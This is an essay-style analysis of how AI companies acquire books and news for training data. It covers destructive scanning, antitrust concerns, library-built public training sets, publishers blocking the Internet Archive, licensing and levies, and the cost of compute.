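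Amazon does the same, as 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* revealed in August 2026. A bookseller had told the reporter Emanuel Maiberg about orders for hundreds of unrelated books. Maiberg had a tracking device put in one order and followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas. Employees there said they only received books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In KALW's *Why tech companies are buying up tons of rare old books* (2026), Maiberg says Amazon confirmed that it used the site for AI training data. In its statement, the company says only that it buys books "through commercial channels" to improve its products and services. Maiberg believes that Amazon did not originally set up the site for AI training and that it also uses the site for other purposes.

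Maiberg attributes the demand to "model collapse", in which models get worse when they train on text written by other models. AI firms have already collected most of the human writing on the web, so they turn to books that are hard to find online. Human writing is still valuable to these firms, but Anthropic told Tom's Guide that it trains Claude partly on data it generates itself, so model collapse can't fully explain the demand.

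Anthropic denies buying and destroying "rare" or "antiquarian" books and says that it buys from regular commercial markets. Fortune (2026) carried much the same statement. Maiberg uses "rare" to mean books on niche subjects, self-published books and manuals for products that no longer exist, rather than first editions of *Oliver Twist*. Few people value these books now, and a manual might cost two dollars and still be one of the last copies. Anthropic's denial could therefore be true even if it has destroyed books that are rare in Maiberg's sense.

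### Could a few firms become the sole holders?

On August 21, 2026, the Demand Progress Education Fund, a US advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to find out how many last copies of books AI firms were destroying and whether this was an unfair method of competition. Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026) reports that more than a dozen groups backed the request, including the Consumer Federation of America. The groups did not ask the FTC to restrict AI training.

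Demand Progress Education Fund (2026) bases its case on "input foreclosure", in which a dominant firm cuts its rivals off from something they need. The supply of text written before generative AI is limited, and some of it survives only in undigitized books. If a firm buys the last copy of such a book, scans it and destroys the paper, it holds the only text, which rivals can't train on and the public can't read. The firm could also change or delete the text without anyone noticing. Common Dreams' *'Hoard and Destroy'?* (2026) quotes the group's warning that the richest firms could become "the sole holders of humanity's written works". Kahle makes a similar complaint about publishers that keep the only master copy of a work, though in this case the firm that bought the book would hold it.

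The argument depends heavily on how many of the destroyed books were last copies, and Demand Progress concedes that outsiders cannot know. If other copies of a book remain on sale, Anthropic's purchase does not stop a rival from buying one. Anthropic reportedly spent millions of dollars on millions of books, a sum that a well-funded start-up or a national library could also afford. Losing the last copy of an obscure manual would hurt historians, but it would hardly determine which company builds the best model. The case for preserving these books is therefore stronger than the antitrust case. Firms could address much of the preservation concern by checking each title against a shared library catalogue before cutting up the book, and by giving a library any book for which the catalogue lists no other copy.

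*AI Companies Are Destroying Books* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, rejects the alarm over book destruction. It endorses Jack Nicastro's argument in the magazine Reason that destructive scanning is an efficient way to digitize print and helps companies comply with copyright law. The ruling in *Bartz* supports his legal point, because the judge relied on the destruction of the print copies. The ruling therefore gives firms a legal reason to discard the paper as well as a practical one.

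The Authors Guild, a trade group for writers, suggests that AI firms do have lawful ways to get books. In comments to the White House science office, the Guild (2025) agreed that a competitive language model needs hundreds of thousands or millions of books. But it said that publishers and licensing companies were already offering licences at affordable prices, and that the big AI companies had recently turned most of them down. The Guild has an interest in calling the licences affordable because it wants its members to earn money from them. A price that suits Amazon may also be too high for a university. Still, if publishers will license their books to any developer, no AI firm can easily control the supply.

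### A training set run by libraries

Dan Cohen, a historian and university librarian, sees AI firms' demand for books as an opportunity for libraries. In 2024 he and Dave Hansen, the executive director of the Authors Alliance, wrote an essay titled "Books Are Big AI's Achilles' Heel". They argued that the leading AI firms had vast money and computing power but badly needed books, which libraries have in abundance. They proposed that libraries create a training set of books for the public good rather than commercial use, which they said would diversify and strengthen AI development. Cohen returned to the proposal in his newsletter in April 2026. By then, authors and publishers had filed dozens of lawsuits over the firms' use of pirated books.

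Harvard Law School's *Harvard's Library Innovation Lab launches initiative to use public domain data* describes the Institutional Data Initiative, which launched in December 2024 with a plan to release the text of nearly one million public domain books for AI training. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Need a Carnegie Moment for the Age of AI* makes a wider case for public "AI libraries". These libraries would let smaller developers build alternatives to the big firms' models, and would help academics and nonprofits do AI research and safety testing.

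A collection of public domain books would consist mostly of books from before 1931, because US copyright on older books lasts 95 years. A model trained only on that collection would lack information about later inventions such as the transistor. Most of the books that libraries let Google scan are newer and out of print. The *Bartz* ruling offers limited help with these, because the judge approved scans that the buyer kept to itself, and sharing a training set would mean distributing them. Libraries could avoid distributing the scans by training a model on their own machines and releasing only the model. HathiTrust already lets researchers analyse copyrighted books on its computers without taking the text away. Releasing a model would go further, and a court might object if the model could reproduce long passages.

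Books would also make up only a small part of a large model's training data. A million books of 80,000 words each contain 80 billion words, or a little over 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a million books would be around one percent of that, and all eight million of the Archive's books would be about six percent. Books may matter more than the same amount of other text, since Anthropic wanted them for the quality of the writing. But a public developer would still need a great deal of other text, and enough computing power to train on it. Demand Progress complains that the leading AI firms have secured special access to scarce computing through deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A group of libraries with an excellent collection of books might still have to rent computers from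 one of those three companies.

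## Whether open archives check the large AI firms or feed them

Kahle wants many institutions to build AI on shared collections, but Google and OpenAI can also get anything a library puts online for those institutions. Since 2025, a growing number of newspapers have tried to stop the Archive from saving their pages because they believe AI firms can use it to get articles the newspapers are trying to keep from them.

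### The publishers' case

Suppose a local newspaper spends $50,000 investigating a hospital. An AI firm that trains on the story, or whose chatbot summarizes it, can answer people's questions about the hospital without sending them to the newspaper, which then loses subscribers and advertising. The newspaper could recover some of the money by selling the firm a licence, but the firm has less reason to buy one if the Wayback Machine has a free copy. The newspaper can also check its server logs and block an AI firm's crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, but it can't see who takes copies from the Archive. Closing off access to those copies therefore protects the income that pays for future investigations, without which there would be less journalism to preserve.

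Graham James, a New York Times spokesman, says in The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* that AI companies are already using Times articles from the Archive to compete with the newspaper. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, called the Wayback Machine "an amazing resource", according to the Internet Archive, but he blocked it because he feared that its contents would reach small AI developers as well as big ones. Kahle hopes to help those small developers, so Thompson would have reason to object even if no AI firm were dominant.

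### Counting the blocks

Nieman Lab reported in January 2026 that the Times was "hard blocking" the Archive, meaning its servers refuse the Archive's crawlers. The Guardian took a narrower step, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. It removed its articles from the Archive's APIs, which programs use to request data, and from the Wayback Machine's address search. The Guardian's home pages and topic pages remain.

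Nieman Lab counted the blocks using a journalist's database of robots.txt files from 1,167 news sites. A robots.txt file lists the bots that a site wants to keep out. The reporters found 241 sites that disallowed at least one of four bots associated with the Archive. By May the total had reached 382, including 342 local outlets, according to Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*. More than 90% of the 382 were in the United States.

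Part of that increase may come from a change in method, because in May the reporters also checked sites outside the database and added Heritrix, the Archive's crawling software, to their list of bots. They kept one bot name that the Archive says the Wayback Machine doesn't use, because publishers believed it did and were blocking it. A robots.txt file is only a request that bots stay away, so the count shows what publishers want, not how many pages the Archive has failed to save.

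A few companies made most of these decisions. USA Today Co., the largest US newspaper publisher, owned about 200 of the 241 sites in January, and by May five of the seven largest local publishers had sites on the list. Kahle complains that a few companies control what people can read, and these few companies have restricted the archiving of newspapers in hundreds of towns. Two of the five publishers belong to Alden Global Capital, which Nieman Lab calls a "vulture hedge fund", and licence fees protect journalism only if owners like Alden spend them on reporters.

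### The replies from the Archive and EFF

Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, calls the publishers' fears "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). In Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director*, a podcast transcript, he says the Archive doesn't generally offer its saved web pages in bulk, apart from some collections of government pages. People view them one at a time through what he calls a "thin straw". The Archive limits how fast anyone can request pages and works with Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, to detect bots. At the Times's request, it also switched off a feature that listed the saved addresses on the newspaper's site, so a scraper must now find them elsewhere.

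EFF's Joe Mullin defends the Archive as a historical record in Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026). Newspapers sometimes change or remove articles without saying so, and the saved page may be the only proof. Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million news articles in the Archive. The Internet Archive also cites a Pew Research Center study that found 38% of web pages from 2013 were gone a decade later. One of the Archive's data scientists estimated that the Wayback Machine had saved about 15% of the vanished pages in Pew's sample. The Archive therefore misses most pages that disappear, but it has the only copy of many others.

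Mullin and Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder, also argue that blocking the Archive won't stop AI training. They are probably right, since AI firms already hold years of news and have other ways to get more. But publishers can benefit without stopping training, because a licence is worth more when unlicensed copies are harder to get. Masnick himself describes the blocking as a negotiating tactic. EFF's legal argument gives publishers another reason to block the Archive. Mullin thinks there is a strong case that training is fair use. If the courts agree, publishers will have no copyright claim to payment for training, and control over access will be the main thing they have left to sell.

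The argument about the historical record is harder for publishers to answer, because the loss is permanent and avoidable. One anonymous Techdirt commenter suggests that a publisher give the Archive a private feed of its articles, which the Archive would save at once but show only after, say, five years. Readers would have to wait to catch an unannounced correction, but historians would lose nothing. Some newsrooms already want the Archive's help. Graham says that more than 300 local newsrooms in the United States have joined a project that archives their work for free.

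### How much AI firms take from the Archive

No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company scraped its articles from the Wayback Machine. But in 2023 the Washington Post found pages from the Wayback Machine in C4, a dataset that Google built from a 2019 web crawl and that developers used to train Google's T5 and Meta's first Llama models. Among C4's roughly 15 million sites, the Times's was the fourth-largest source, The Guardian's the seventh and the Wayback Machine the 187th. AI developers had thus taken far more news directly from the newspapers than from the Archive.

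At the time of that crawl, most newspapers still let almost any bot crawl their sites. Now that they block AI crawlers, the Archive is a more attractive source for AI firms. The Guardian's head of licensing, Robert Hahn, worried most about the Archive's APIs because AI firms want structured data. He conceded that the Wayback Machine itself was "less risky", as Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* notes.

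An incident in May 2023 shows how hard it can be to identify a scraper. Someone used 64 virtual machines on Amazon's cloud to request text files from the Archive so fast that the site went down for about an hour, then did it again a few hours later. The Archive first blamed an AI company but later said the culprit might have been "just an eager user", according to The Desk's *Scrapers briefly cause outage at Internet Archive* (2023). The files came from scanned documents, not news sites, so the incident doesn't prove the publishers' claim. It also shows that limiting each visitor is a weak defense. If the Archive allowed every address one page a second, 64 machines could still collect 5.5 million pages a day. Much stricter limits would obstruct ordinary readers, and another Techdirt commenter complained in early 2026 of being locked out after opening a handful of pages.

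Better data could settle the question. The Archive could publish how many saved news pages it serves to suspected bots each month. In the Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the court could have an expert search the companies' training data for pages with Wayback Machine addresses. If the numbers are small, Kahle's shared collections can stay open to everyone with modest limits. If they are large, libraries may have to approve each bulk user, which would favor university laboratories over hobbyists and start-ups.

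### Licences or levies

Publishers are now trying to sell access together. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Times joined SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for AI licensing, in October 2026. The news agency AFP and The Economist were also among more than 40 new members, according to *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some lawsuits also end in a sale. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial deal.

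Licensing spreads power if the money keeps many newsrooms open, and a coalition might win small newspapers terms they could not get alone. But it raises the cost of building AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. That is about one percent of the newspaper's revenue but most of what the Archive's US operation aims to raise in a year. A group of libraries building AI could hardly afford one such licence, let alone fifty.

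An archived copy is also a poor substitute for a licence. Kendra Albert, a media lawyer, pointed out on the Archive's podcast that a company that pays Reddit for its data probably also gets better metadata and someone to answer questions about it. A newspaper can offer an AI firm today's articles in a clean format, with no risk of a lawsuit. The Archive may therefore do less damage to the licensing market than publishers fear.

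Paul Keller, policy director of the think tank Open Future, argues in *Abundance vs. Scarcity* (2026) that paid access benefits publishers that have bargaining power and leaves small publishers, researchers and cultural institutions worse off. He would instead keep information open, tax the commercial use of AI, and spend the money on public AI and the institutions that produce knowledge. A 1% levy on $50 billion in annual AI sales, for example, would raise $500 million a year, and a library that ran a free service would pay nothing.

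European countries have long collected similar levies on blank tapes and copying devices. However, dividing the money by how often AI systems use each publisher's work could again favour the largest publishers. A levy would also take away the right to refuse, which matters to authors like Sandra Cisneros. Keller admits that his plan is a distant prospect and that neither course works yet. As a stopgap, Open Future has itself proposed that museums and libraries charge AI companies for bulk access, even to works in the public domain.

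Most of the licences' terms are secret, which makes it hard to judge how they affect the market. Outsiders would need to know whether small developers can buy the same material, whether nonprofits pay less, and whether publishers with deals employ more reporters than those without. If publishers charged each developer in proportion to its revenue, licensing might do little harm to Kahle's plan. At prices like the one Amazon pays, licensing would confine libraries to old books, government documents and whatever publishers chose to give them. A levy fits his plan better, because it would leave the collections open and could help pay for computers.

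### Whether data is the bottleneck

The fight over archives matters less if computing power, rather than text, determines who can build AI. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending this year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is about $740 billion, some 25,000 times the Archive's annual US budget. Part of the money pays for ordinary cloud services and for computers that the companies rent to others. Still, a group of libraries with free access to every book and newspaper in the world could not train a model to match the strongest ones. Rosenthal's economic objection to the decentralized web is stronger here, because computers on this scale cost far more than a new social network.

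Using AI, by contrast, is quickly getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost fell much faster in one of its examples. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. At those prices, a library's annual bill for answering a million such questions would have fallen from $300,000 to $400. Questions about long documents cost more because the model has to process the text, but a town library could afford many of the uses that Kahle describes, such as searching old farm bulletins.

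Open-weight models help too. The best ones trail the strongest closed models by only some months, so a library can run a very capable model on hardware it owns or rents from a supplier it chooses. But most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so they don't remove the foreign dependence Kahle fears.

Text still matters, but in one experiment a lack of licensed books and news did not seriously handicap small models. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text and trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar computing power on text that included unlicensed material. But these models were about two years behind the leaders, and larger ones need much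 more text than open sources may be able to supply. A fair test would repeat the comparison with a much larger model and add questions about recent history and local affairs, where newspapers should matter most. If the open model performed as well, Kahle's institutions could do without the disputed material and spend their money on computers.

### What public projects have built

In 2025 Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative released 983,004 books, nearly all in the public domain, from the university library's collection. Google had scanned them for its book project, so a project that Kahle opposed as a monopoly ended up supplying a public training set. The books contain about 242 billion tokens, a small share of what training a large model requires. Anyone can train on them, including Meta, but a university gains more because it has fewer other sources.

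The most ambitious public model so far is Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. It performed well compared with other fully open models but much worse than the leading commercial ones. Doiel (2026), in *Libraries and Archives, a Natural Home for Language Models*, calls publicai.co, which offers Apertus to the public, a promising proof of concept.

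The Apertus team removed the pages of sites whose robots.txt files barred AI crawlers, even pages it had collected before the sites added the bar. A publisher that blocks every bot therefore keeps its work out of a public model that respects its wishes. In this respect, closing the web strengthens the firms that publishers most want to restrain, because richer companies can still buy a licence or use copies they made years ago.

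By a rough calculation, the final training run for such a model would cost about $11 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ in all for the larger Apertus. A modern AI chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours, at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. The total is over a third of what the Archive's US operation aims to raise in a year, but a modest sum for a dozen national libraries acting together.

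Those libraries would have to pay again for each new generation and still keep their websites running. Doiel says AI firms' bots flood library sites every day, and that libraries must either take collections off the public web or buy protection from companies such as Cloudflare. He expects those companies' fees to grow faster than library budgets. He would rather libraries supply good datasets for small, specialized models that run on cheap computers. The Swiss result and the falling price of AI make that plan realistic for river surveys and farm bulletins, where a library's own documents matter more than model size.
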